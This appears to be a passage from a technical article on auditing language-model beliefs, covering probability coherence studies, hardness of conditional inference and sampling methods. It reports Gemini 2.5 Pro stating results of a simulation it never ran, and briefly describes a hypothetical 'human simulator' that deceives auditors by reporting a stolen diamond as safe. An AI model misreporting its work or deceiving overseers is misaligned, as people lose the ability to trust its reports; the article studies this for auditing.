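The residuals were close to zero when a synthetic item stated every number and the task was a calculation. They were largest for linked claims described only in words, with means of 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. No fixed correction would make the answers fit together, because most of the persistent part of the residuals varied from item to item. Overall, Haiku's direct answers were also slightly higher than its indirect ones, while Gemini's were slightly lower.

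Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors relative to the true probability, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A residual of 0.41 means that the direct answer or the indirect one is off by at least 0.2 in log-odds, but it doesn't show which. Among items with residuals above 0.5, the indirect estimate was closer to the truth than the direct one on 64% of Gemini's items and only 28% of Haiku's. An auditor who doesn't know the true answer can therefore use a large residual as a warning, but not to correct the model.

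This is a small study by a single author. The comparisons rest on 95 shared items, and the persistent residuals come from 83 test cases built from 57 items, so the intervals are wide. For example, Opus's persistent residual of 0.00 isn't statistically distinguishable from GPT's 0.08. Three of the models also ran at a different reasoning setting from the rest. The three wordings differ only in an opening phrase such as "How likely is it that", so an inconsistency that persists across them might still disappear if someone rephrased the whole question. And because Potash asked each wording only once, his rewording noise includes any variation between answers to identical requests.

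### Separate chats, single chats and different readouts

Filbry and colleagues found violations far more often, using a stricter criterion on questions about real events. They counted any deviation in 30 scenarios that tested complements, nested events and paraphrases. When they asked the related questions in separate chats, their three models failed more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the researchers asked the related questions in one dialogue, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model, failed only one scenario in 30.

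The improvement helps anyone who needs usable numbers from one conversation. It is weaker evidence of a stable belief, because a model with its earlier answer of 50% in context can be consistent just by subtracting that from 100%. In another conversation, the model could start from 45% and be just as consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's stock return and its possible ranges, with each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B and 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, though accuracy varied much less than coherence. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence about tenfold.

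How well a model's probabilities fit together also depends on how the auditor reads them out. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open language model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from its next-token distribution, and by 0.122 when it wrote the probabilities out. On average, Qwen's token probabilities summed to less than 1 and its written probabilities to more than 1. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation.

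*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested Jev and a similar open model, Laya, by comparing their direct choices among many specific labels with choices rebuilt through broader categories. On a set of customer requests, going through the broader categories lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. As in Potash's study, the more reliable method depended on the model.

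### An explanation from psychology

Researchers first developed many of these tests for people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, using 24 pairs of events such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). People's answers give sums near zero when there are as many added terms as subtracted ones, as in this example, and sums above zero when there are more added terms. The models showed the same pattern, and the larger ones deviated less.

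Zhu and Griffiths considered two explanations, both of which assume a coherent underlying probability θ that the answer reports badly. In one, noise corrupts the samples behind each answer. In the other, which they favour although their data fit both, each answer combines N samples with a prior of strength β, and this pulls it towards 0.5:

$$\text{average answer} = \frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

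With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and its complement becomes 0.18, so the pair still adds up to 1. But if three mutually exclusive labels each have an underlying probability of 1/3, each probability becomes 0.367 and they add up to 1.10.

Jev's answers fit this explanation only in part. A pull towards 0.5 would raise the single-label answers and lower the answers about their complements by the same amount. Jev's probabilities for the three single labels added up to 1.14 on average, and Li and colleagues found that these answers were 0.047 too high. When they described the complement as "either of the other two labels", the answers were 0.043 too low, as predicted. When they described it as "not" the label, the answers were 0.007 too high, which the pull does not explain.

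### No beliefs, or a noisy report of them

These results could mean that a model with incoherent answers has no beliefs to report. If the probability it states for a Democratic win depends on whether the question contains the word "not", it is hard to say which number is the belief. Filbry and colleagues come close to this view when they attribute the conflicts between chats to "the absence of a persistent common representation".

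However, incoherence shows only that the answers can't all accurately report the same distribution, and the fault could lie in the reporting. Qwen's two readouts make opposite errors, so at least some of the incoherence must come from how the researchers obtained the numbers. People also give incoherent probabilities, and few would conclude that they have no beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs, and Joy likewise says that claims about internal beliefs would need more evidence.

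The opposite reading is that the model has coherent beliefs and reports them with noise. If so, averaging repeated answers should reduce the errors, which can be tested. If the residuals from m askings have independent errors with mean zero and variance σ², their average has variance σ²/m. Averaging over nine wordings would reduce GLM's noise from 0.53 to about 0.18. Averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every time, so Gemini's persistent residual of 0.28 would remain. Li and colleagues put every question to Jev twice and averaged the answers, which only reduced the complement error from 0.064 to 0.063. Noise alone can't explain the results for Jev, or for Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek in Potash's study.

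A model's beliefs could be coherent even if its stated probabilities are not, if the beliefs are systematically distorted when it reports them, as in the account that Zhu and Griffiths favour. Supporting this explanation requires specifying the distortion in advance and testing it on new questions. If the distortion may differ from one question to the next, any answers are compatible with any beliefs, and the claim that the beliefs are coherent has no content.

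The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right, but it limits how precisely an auditor can talk about "the model's probability". Gemini 2.5 Pro's two answers about the election imply different chances of a Democratic win, 50% and 45%. Calculating either number to within a tenth of a percentage point would not close the five-point gap between them or show which one to calculate.

### Coherent answers that are false

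Passing every coherence test doesn't make the answers true. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, because the certainty is a probability distribution. Coherent answers can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy all their identities without using any information about the item, by giving each of three labels a probability of 1/3 and each complement 2/3.

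In a less obvious case, Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify an invented protein from two measurements, a problem whose posterior had no exact formula. The model correctly chose simulation, but it couldn't run code and reported results from a simulation it never ran. Its four probabilities added up to 1, but it gave 0.847 to a class whose true posterior probability was about 0.261. With a tool for running code, it gave that class 0.266.

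The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe would be harder to catch. If it performs exact inference in the human network, all its answers come from one distribution, so they will satisfy any identity an auditor checks, even when the simulator reports that a stolen diamond is safe.

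## Why exact answers, and some approximate ones, are out of reach

Even when a model defines a single distribution, no known method answers every query quickly. Enumeration becomes too slow as variables are added. Theorems from the 1990s show that no exact algorithm is fast on every model, unless some widely held assumptions about computation are wrong. For conditional queries, the same theorems rule out an algorithm that quickly gives even rough approximations on every model.

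### A model with a formula inside it

The proofs rest on the *satisfiability* problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, use this formula as an example:

$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

The formula is true if A₁ is true, or if A₄ is false and the values of A₂ and A₃ make the first bracket true. Of the 16 possible assignments, 11 satisfy it. Checking one assignment takes a single pass through the formula, but nobody knows a method that always finds a satisfying assignment quickly when there are many variables.

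Suppose that a model writes 30 random bits, one for each variable of a fixed formula, and then writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", whichever is correct. The probability of "satisfied" is the number of solutions divided by 2^30. As with the alarm, 18,445 independent runs are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the formula. If the formula has exactly one solution, the true probability is about 9 × 10^-10 and the estimate will almost certainly be 0. That is well within 0.01 of the true value, but an auditor can't use it to tell whether the formula has a solution, because a formula with none would also give an estimate of 0.

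To condition on "satisfied" by simulation, an auditor runs the model until the word appears, which takes about a billion runs on average if the formula has one solution. A cleverer method might be faster, but any method that answers such queries even roughly can also find a solution. Suppose a method is always within 0.49 of the truth. The auditor asks for the probability that the first bit is 1, given "satisfied". If the answer is 0.5 or more, the true probability is at least 0.01, so some solution starts with 1. If the answer is below 0.5, some solution starts with 0. The auditor adds that value to the evidence and repeats the process for the next bit. After 30 queries every variable has a value. This assignment is a solution if the formula has any, so if it fails a final check, the formula has none.

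A fast method with a guaranteed error of 0.49 would therefore solve satisfiability fast. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so reliably beating a constant guess is hard in the worst case. Trying every assignment is feasible for 30 variables but not for 300.

### What the theorems prove

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) summarizes the main results. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, such as satisfiability, for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. This means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, and most experts believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP).

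Problem size here means the total size of the network's probability tables, so the encoding has to be compact. A single "satisfied" variable with 30 parents would need a table with over a billion rows. Instead, the network can have one variable for each clause (a bracket in the formula) and a chain of variables that record whether all clauses so far are true. For a formula with 30 variables and 120 three-variable clauses, this takes 269 network variables and fewer than 1,500 numbers.

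Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996) covers counting. An exact answer to P(satisfied) gives the number of solutions, and counting solutions is complete for the class #P, which theorists believe to be much harder than NP. Counting remains hard even for formulas without negations, where setting every variable to true always gives a solution. Roth also showed that approximating the count is hard. An estimate with a relative error below 100% must be positive if there are any solutions and zero if there are none, so it reveals whether a solution exists. Huggins describes the approximation as #P-complete too. Lin and colleagues say only that Roth proved it NP-hard, which is safer because a randomized algorithm with access to an NP solver can approximate such counts.

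In 1993 Dagum and Luby proved that approximating conditional queries to within an absolute error is also hard. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee such an approximation in polynomial time unless P = NP. No randomized algorithm can do so with high probability unless NP lies inside RP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly while erring only when the correct answer is "yes". Theorists consider that about as unlikely as P = NP.

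| Query | Exact answer | Fixed relative error | Fixed absolute error below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | hard | hard | easy, by sampling |
| With evidence | hard | hard | hard |

*Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) draws the same contrast. Deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is equally hard with and without evidence, but approximating the probability is harder with evidence. The slides *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees* point out that 0.546780 in place of 0.546781 might be acceptable, whereas 0.01 in place of 0.96 typically is not. An error bound of 0.49 would rule out the second error, but no fast algorithm can guarantee even that bound for every network. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, showed that several weaker goals that practitioners adopt in place of exact counting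 are also computationally hard.

### Continuing a text and inferring its beginning

The model that writes an assignment and then a verdict is a small language model. Its next-token probabilities are easy to compute, because the bits are random and the verdict only requires checking the assignment. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, use almost the same construction to prove hardness for language models. Their model writes random bits and stops immediately if they satisfy the formula, but adds one more token if they don't. The probability that the text ends right after the bits is the number of solutions divided by the number of assignments. Computing this probability is #P-hard, even though the only evidence is where the text ends.

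To sample exactly under a condition on the ending, a program must compute at every step how likely the text so far is to end up meeting the condition. This requires a sum over all possible continuations, even for a condition as simple as ending in the word "love", an example from *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025). Filling a gap between a fixed opening and a fixed ending is hard for the same reason. Pachet and Roy note that practical systems rerank candidates, reweight tokens or train a separate model to fill gaps. These methods can all produce good texts, but usually with the wrong probabilities, and the user generally doesn't know which valid texts the system can still produce.

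Arithmetic shows the asymmetry. If a text gives two numbers and then their product, continuing it takes multiplication, but recovering the numbers from the product takes factoring. Factoring is easy for 8,051 (83 × 97) but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible on ordinary computers for the product of two random primes of many hundreds of digits. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state such a product and then its prime factors. A program can produce these documents easily by choosing the primes first. A language model has to write the product first and would then have to factor it, so for long enough numbers its distribution has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the correct one. The result assumes that no fast algorithm factors more than 1% of random products, so it concerns typical cases rather than rare worst ones.

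Lin and colleagues show that more training can't remove such limits. They assume that satisfiability stays hard even for a program with stored advice, provided the advice grows only polynomially with the length of the input. A trained network is such a program, with its weights as the advice, so the theorems hold however much data and computation went into finding the weights. The difficult distribution consists of texts that state a formula and then a satisfying assignment. Comparing the probabilities of two complete texts is easy, since it only requires checking each text's assignment and length, but predicting the first bit after the formula is hard because it requires determining whether any solution starts with that bit. No standard language model can match this distribution unless its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. A further theorem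 rules out approximating the nonzero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor, even with randomness.

These theorems concern what a language model can represent, whereas an auditor wants to condition an existing model. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) connects the two questions. It shows that if P ≠ NP, there is an efficient language model and an easily checked property such that no efficient language model can produce exactly the texts with that property that the first model can produce. Conditioning an efficient language model can therefore give a posterior that no efficient language model represents. This also limits how well another network can be trained to supply the posterior.

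Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text lets a language model express much more if it comes before the visible text, but nothing more if it comes after. When the hidden text comes first, the probability of the visible text is a sum over all the hidden texts that could have preceded it. A model that reasons privately before it answers has this structure. An auditor can estimate how often the model gives a certain answer by running it many times, but inferring which reasoning is likely to have preceded a rare answer is hard, because it requires inferring earlier text from later text.

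### Classes of models with fast answers

Hardness proofs apply to a class of models as a whole, and inference can still be tractable for some smaller classes within it. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, trace the difficulty to conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Their randomized algorithm gives a good relative approximation in polynomial time when the network meets a condition that Huggins explains in terms of ratios. Each value of each variable has a ratio of its highest to its lowest conditional probability across all settings of the variable's parents, and the largest of these ratios must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. In the alarm network the largest ratio is 95, because the alarm sounds with probability 0.95 under some settings and 0.01 under another. In the formula network it is infinite,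 because each clause is either certainly true or certainly false.

The guarantee still depends on the amount of evidence. The algorithm weights simulated runs by how well they fit the evidence, and each observed variable can change a run's weight by the ratio just described. Even with a ratio of only 2, fifty observed variables can make two weights differ by a factor of 10^15, so a lot of weak evidence can have the same effect as one decisive observation. Language models can have much larger ratios, since a token can be almost certain after one opening and have a probability of one in a billion after another, and their evidence often spans many tokens. Giving every text a positive probability doesn't remove the difficulty, because Lin and colleagues' result on approximation still holds in that case.

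A second class consists of networks with low *treewidth*, a measure of how close a graph is to a tree. In a chain of 300 yes/no variables where each depends only on the one before it, a program can sum out the first variable, store the result as a small table over the second, and continue. This takes about 1,200 multiplications instead of a sum over 2^300 states. In a more connected network, the intermediate tables cover more variables. With the best possible order of elimination, the largest table covers one more variable than the treewidth, so it has about two million entries at a treewidth of 20 and about 10^30 at a treewidth of 100.

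*Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) traces this approach to Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter in 1988 and cites later work suggesting that the dependence on treewidth may be unavoidable. If a further conjecture holds, the paper's results imply that deterministic algorithms also need memory that grows exponentially with treewidth. In a language model, each token depends on all earlier ones, so a text of 100 tokens has a treewidth of 99 and elimination saves no computation over enumeration. Hidden Markov models avoid this problem because a small hidden state summarizes the whole past, which is why Shai and colleagues could calculate the correct belief states in their experiments.

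*Probabilistic circuits* take the opposite approach, in that their designers build the distribution so that queries are easy. A common type, the *sum-product network*, has simple distributions at its leaves and combines them with two operations. A product multiplies distributions over separate sets of variables, and a sum takes a weighted average of distributions over the same variables. The alarm model fits this form:

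$$0.01\,[V]\,S_{0.05}\,A_{0.95} + 0.99\,[\lnot V]\,\bigl(0.05\,[S]\,A_{0.30} + 0.95\,[\lnot S]\,A_{0.01}\bigr)$$

V, S and A stand for a valve fault, a sensor fault and the alarm. A bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a subscript gives the probability that a variable is true. Replacing every factor for a variable with 1 ignores that variable. Ignoring both faults gives the same P(alarm) as the table, 0.0338. Setting the bracket for a working valve to 0 leaves 0.0095, and dividing that by 0.0338 gives the posterior probability of a valve fault, 0.281. Each calculation takes one pass through the circuit, so the time grows only in proportion to the number of connections.

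These classes make it easier to compute marginal and conditional probabilities, but not always to find the single most probable explanation of some evidence, which auditors might also want. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, proved that finding or approximating this explanation in belief networks is NP-hard even without extreme probabilities. Conaty, Mauá and de Campos (2017), in *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks*, proved the same for sum-product networks, even ones only a few layers deep. The problem becomes easy only with the extra restriction that at most one branch of each sum is nonzero for any complete state.

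### Samples that run out under long conditions

*Tractable Uncertainty for Structure Learning* (Wang, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2022) compared circuits with samples on a problem in which the conditions can grow long. The task was to infer a graph of causes among 16 variables from 100 observations. Many graphs fit so little data, so the answer is a posterior over graphs. One sampler, GADGET, represented the posterior by 10,000 graphs, and another, DIBS, by 30. The paper's method, TRUST, uses one of these samplers to choose a circuit's structure and then fits the circuit's weights to the posterior.

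They picked some edges of the true graph at random and conditioned each posterior on all of them being present. As the number of edges grew, the sample-based posteriors more often contained no graph that met the condition, while the circuits kept much better coverage. Graphs that contain every chosen edge can be too rare to appear in a sample. If each of 16 edges independently had a posterior probability of 0.5, all of them would be present in one graph out of 65,536, and a sample of 10,000 graphs would have only a 14% chance of containing one.

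The researchers also measured how well each method ranked the remaining possible edges after conditioning. The score is the probability that a true edge ranks above an absent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Edges in the condition | GADGET (10,000 samples) | TRUST with GADGET |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.905 ± 0.073 | 0.903 ± 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.888 ± 0.089 | 0.933 ± 0.048 |
| 16 | 0.876 ± 0.081 | 0.957 ± 0.077 |

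The ± values are standard deviations over 30 runs. With four edges, the circuit and the samples did equally well. With more edges, the circuit improved because it had more information, but the samples got worse despite having the same information. When a sample contained no matching graph, Wang and colleagues used its unconditional probabilities, so GADGET's scores at 16 edges partly reflect answers that ignore the condition. The circuit gives exact answers for its own distribution, but that distribution only approximates the posterior and restricts each variable to a chosen set of possible parents. Still, the study shows that a sample from the posterior can be good enough for short conditions and useless for long ones.

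### From hard worst cases to unreliable audits

The hardness theorems suggest an argument against relying on audits that use approximate inference:

1. Auditing a model's beliefs involves conditional queries, including some with improbable evidence or evidence that comes after the unknown.
2. Unless NP lies inside RP, no fast algorithm answers all such queries with an error below 0.5 for every model whose next-token probabilities are easy to compute.
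3. Nobody has shown that large trained models belong to a class for which a fast algorithm exists.
4. An auditor therefore has no advance guarantee that the answers are accurate.

The conclusion is only about guarantees. The answers may still be right, and an auditor may be able to check a particular answer after computing it.

An auditor might avoid the first premise by opening the prompt with the report of an alarm and then asking about the valve, instead of conditioning on that report at the end of a text. This takes little computation, but it is a different query, because the model may assign different probabilities to a text that reports the alarm first and one that reports it last. Similarly, stated probabilities are often inconsistent when an auditor obtains them in different ways.

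The usual objection is that trained models aren't worst cases. The theorems require only that one family of models be difficult, and nobody trains a model to hide the solution of a formula. Practical experience supports this objection. Dechter and Rish (2003) acknowledge that approximation within given error bounds is NP-hard, but note that some approximation strategies work well in practice. Modern satisfiability solvers also solve many industrial formulas with very large numbers of variables. Lin and colleagues leave open whether their limits apply to most distributions or only to special ones.

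However, if a general-purpose language model can check an assignment against any formula in its prompt, some of the queries an auditor could pose are hard, and the factoring example shows that hard queries need not be rare or contrived. An auditor may never need to ask them, but a guarantee for the remaining queries requires a specific property that makes them easy. Knowing only that they aren't worst cases is not enough. Language models don't have low treewidth, and a useful limit on the ratios of their conditional probabilities is implausible.

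Fitting a probabilistic circuit to the model looks more promising, because the auditor could compute exact answers for the circuit. The auditor would then have to show that the circuit is close enough to the model, and a small overall distance between them doesn't guarantee similar answers to conditional queries. Suppose some evidence has probability 0.001 under both, and given that evidence, the probability of a fault is 1 under the model and 0 under the circuit. The total variation distance between the two distributions could still be as small as 0.001.

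## Drawing samples and weighting them

Sampling avoids summing over every state. An auditor runs the model many times and counts how often an event occurs, which gives a *Monte Carlo* estimate of its probability. This works well for queries without evidence, as long as a small absolute error is enough. Rare events and evidence increase the computation needed, sometimes beyond what is feasible. Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo can reduce it by drawing from another distribution and weighting the draws to correct for the difference.

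### Draws without evidence

Suppose an event has probability p under the model and occurs in a share p̂ of n independent draws. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that p̂ is far from p. The proof relies on Markov's inequality, by which a positive random quantity reaches a value a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applying this to the exponential of λn(p̂ − p), for any λ > 0, gives

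$$P(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda n(\hat p - p)}\right] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}$$

Because the draws are independent, the mean in the middle is a product of n factors, one for each draw. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) for a variable between 0 and 1. The bound is tightest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so

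$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε = 0.01, the right-hand side falls to 0.05 when n = ln(40)/0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 draws. This number does not depend on the number of states. Enumerating GPT-2's possible paths to a token 30 steps ahead would take about 10^136 terms, but 18,445 sampled continuations estimate that token's probability to within 0.01 with at least 95% probability. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

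Achieving a small relative error takes many more draws when the event is rare. If p is one in a million, 18,445 draws have a 98% chance of not containing the event. The standard deviation of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the typical relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of times the event occurs. Reducing this error to 10% takes np = 100, or 10^8 draws, and staying within 10% with 95% confidence takes almost four times as many. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that as p shrinks towards zero, plain sampling stays accurate in relative terms if and only if np grows without limit. For very rare outputs, auditors need estimators designed for them.

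### Rejecting draws or weighting them

*Rejection sampling* discards every draw in which the evidence doesn't occur. The alarm sounds with probability 0.0338, so rejection keeps about 3.4% of the runs. These are exact, independent draws from the posterior, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. But the average number of runs needed for each kept draw is inversely proportional to the probability of the evidence. If the evidence is a particular sequence of ten tokens, each with probability 0.1 given those before it, rejection keeps only one run in 10^10 on average.

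Even small problems can make rejection slow. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) use one snapshot of an agent's position on a 7 × 7 grid to infer which of three gems it is heading for. Earlier researchers had simulated whole journeys and needed over 300,000 per goal, because most missed the observed square. Chandra and colleagues instead started each journey at the observed square, traced it forwards to the goal and backwards to a possible starting point, and weighted it to correct for the way they had chosen it. Ten journeys per goal gave results of comparable quality. The method requires a way to generate the past from the present, which is easy on a grid because each square has only a few neighbours, but a language model provides no quick way to generate the text that came before a given ending.

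An auditor who can't sample past events conditional on the evidence can still avoid simulating the evidence. In the alarm example, the auditor only needs to draw the faults from the prior and weight each draw by the probability of an alarm given those faults.

| Faults | Prior probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.0005 | 0.95 |
| valve only | 0.0095 | 0.95 |
| sensor only | 0.0495 | 0.30 |
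| neither | 0.9405 | 0.01 |

The average weight is 0.0338, which is the probability of an alarm. To estimate P(valve fault | alarm), the auditor divides the total weight of the draws with a valve fault by the total weight of all draws. The auditor uses every draw, but 94% of them have a weight of only 0.01 and contribute little to the estimate.

The *effective sample size* measures this loss. If n independent values have the same variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σw²/(Σw)². A plain average of m draws has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

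$$m = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

so m is the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. For a large sample, m/n approaches the squared mean weight divided by the mean squared weight:

$$\frac{0.033755^2}{0.01 \times 0.95^2 + 0.0495 \times 0.30^2 + 0.9405 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{0.001139}{0.013574} \approx 0.084$$

Ten thousand draws are therefore worth about 839 posterior draws with weighting and 338 with rejection. The same formula applies to rejection, where each weight is either 0 or 1.

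The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb, because its derivation ignores any connection between a draw's weight and the answer it gives. Draws with a valve fault are rare and carry the largest weights. When the variance calculation accounts for this, a weighted draw is worth only 4.6% of a posterior draw for the valve query, against 8.7% for the sensor query. Weighting needs fewer draws than rejection for both queries, but the saving is much smaller for the valve.

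### Importance sampling

Weighting draws from the prior is a special case of *importance sampling*. The auditor can draw from any proposal distribution q that can produce every state possible under the target, and weights each draw by the target's probability divided by q's. The auditor can leave out the target's normalizing constant, because it cancels when dividing by the total weight.

A poor approximation can still be a useful proposal. The earlier approximation, which treats the two faults as independent given the alarm, gives "exactly one fault" a probability of 0.480 instead of the correct 0.707. When it is used as a proposal, the effective sample size is 79% of the draws, and the weighted estimate converges to 0.707. Even tossing a fair coin for each fault gives an effective sample size of 73% of the draws.

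The ideal proposal is the posterior itself. Every weight then equals the probability of the evidence, so a single draw is enough to compute it. An auditor who could draw from the posterior wouldn't need the weights, but this ideal case shows that a good proposal should resemble the posterior.

### The exponential sample size

Small mismatches between proposal and target multiply across independent parts of a model. With 100 independent copies of the plant, each with its alarm sounding, and a proposal that tosses a fair coin for every possible fault, the effective fraction falls from 0.73 for one plant to 0.73^100, or about 2 × 10^-14.

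Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the KL divergence from target to proposal determines the required number of draws in many large problems. Call this divergence L, and let ρ be the target's probability for a state divided by the proposal's. If n = e^(L+t) for some t ≥ 0, the average error in an estimated probability is at most

$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P\left(\ln \rho(Y) > L + t/2\right)}$$

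where Y is a draw from the target. If n = e^(L−t) instead, a similar bound shows that some estimates are likely to be badly wrong. The reason is that L is the average of ln ρ under the target. When ln ρ stays near its average, a typical target state is about e^L times as probable under the target as under the proposal. Such states together then have a proposal probability of about e^(−L), so it takes around e^L draws to find one.

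For the 100 plants, L is 25.6 nats, so around 10^11 draws are needed. Using the effective sample size instead gives about 5 × 10^13, because it depends on the variance of the weights, and extremely large but improbable weights can dominate that variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that calculating the sample size from the variance often gives a needlessly large number.

For texts, L is the sum of the mismatches at each token, averaged over texts from the target. A small mismatch of 0.1 nats arises, for example, when the target gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28 and the proposal gives each 0.5. Over 300 tokens, this adds up to 30 nats, which requires about e^30, or 10^13, draws. The threshold isn't sharp. If all 300 tokens are independent choices of this kind, ln ρ has a standard deviation of 7.3, a factor of about 1,500 in either direction. Still, an auditor limited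 to a million draws would need an average mismatch below about 0.05 nats per token.

### When the weights look healthy

The exponential rule depends on ln ρ staying close to its average, and Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example where it doesn't. The proposal picks a whole number from 1 to N uniformly, while the target gives about half its probability to N and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers. If N is a million, L is only 6.2 nats, so the rule suggests 500 draws. But even 10,000 draws have a 99% chance of missing N. If they miss it, every draw has the same weight, the effective sample size is 10,000, and the estimated probability of N is 0 instead of 0.5.

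Something similar could happen in an audit if half of the posterior lies on texts in a language that the proposal almost never produces. The effective sample size is computed only from the draws the auditor has seen, so it can't reveal missing texts. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance, another common check, has a similar fault. For any chosen tolerance, it will probably fall below that tolerance by some sample size that doesn't depend on how far apart the two distributions are. Their own check, the average share of the total weight held by the largest single weight, is more reliable on many natural problems but fails in the example above.

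Beh and colleagues replace the exponential rule with the exact condition that n must become large compared with the ratio ρ of nearly every draw from the target. In the example, half of the target's draws have a ratio of about 500,000, so n must be far larger than that. But checking this condition, like calculating L, requires knowing the target, which the auditor is trying to find out.

### Extending, weighting and resampling

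When the required sample is too large, the alternative is to bring the proposal and the target closer together. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests doing this with a tempering scheme, which moves towards the target through intermediate distributions. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) uses intermediate distributions too, and for language models these are usually distributions over longer and longer beginnings of a text. The program keeps K partial texts, called *particles*, and repeats three steps:

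1. **Extend.** Add a token from the proposal to each particle.
2. **Weight.** Give each particle a weight for how well its new token fits the evidence, corrected for any difference between the proposal and the model.
3. **Resample.** Draw K particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. This copies promising particles and drops poor ones.

Suppose the evidence is that each of the next 20 tokens has some property, and that each token independently has it with probability 0.5. The probability that all 20 have it is about one in a million, so a sample of 1,000 complete texts would have a 0.1% chance of including a success. SMC with 1,000 particles loses about half of them at each step and replaces them with copies of the survivors. It ends with about 500 successful texts, and multiplying together the fractions that survive each of the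 20 steps estimates the probability of the evidence with a typical relative error of 14%. Plain sampling would need about 52 million texts for the same accuracy.

In general, the estimate for the probability of the evidence is the product of the average weight at each step. It is unbiased even with few particles, meaning its average over many runs equals the true value. A conditional probability estimated from the final particles is a ratio and can be biased when there are few particles.

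Copying makes it harder to infer how a text began, which auditors often want to know. After enough resampling, all the particles descend from the same early beginning. Even when the weights are always equal, 32 particles that are resampled at every token share a single ancestor after about 62 tokens on average. In a 300-token text, they will almost certainly all have the same first token, so the estimated posterior probability of any given first token will be 0 or 1, whatever its true value. Resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold slows this loss of diversity.

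### Twist functions

The 20-token example is easy because the program can check the evidence one token at a time. Often the evidence appears only at the end, as with a final sentence or a classifier's output on the whole text. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) points out that standard SMC then has nothing to guide it during generation. In these cases, it does no better than weighting complete texts.

A *twist function* ψ fills the gap by estimating how likely a partial text is to meet the condition. If p is the model and q the proposal, the weight of a particle at token t becomes

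$$w_t = \frac{p(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1})}{q(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1})} \cdot \frac{\psi_t(s_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(s_{1:t-1})}$$

Finally, a particle gains weight when a new token makes the condition more likely and loses weight when the token makes it less likely.

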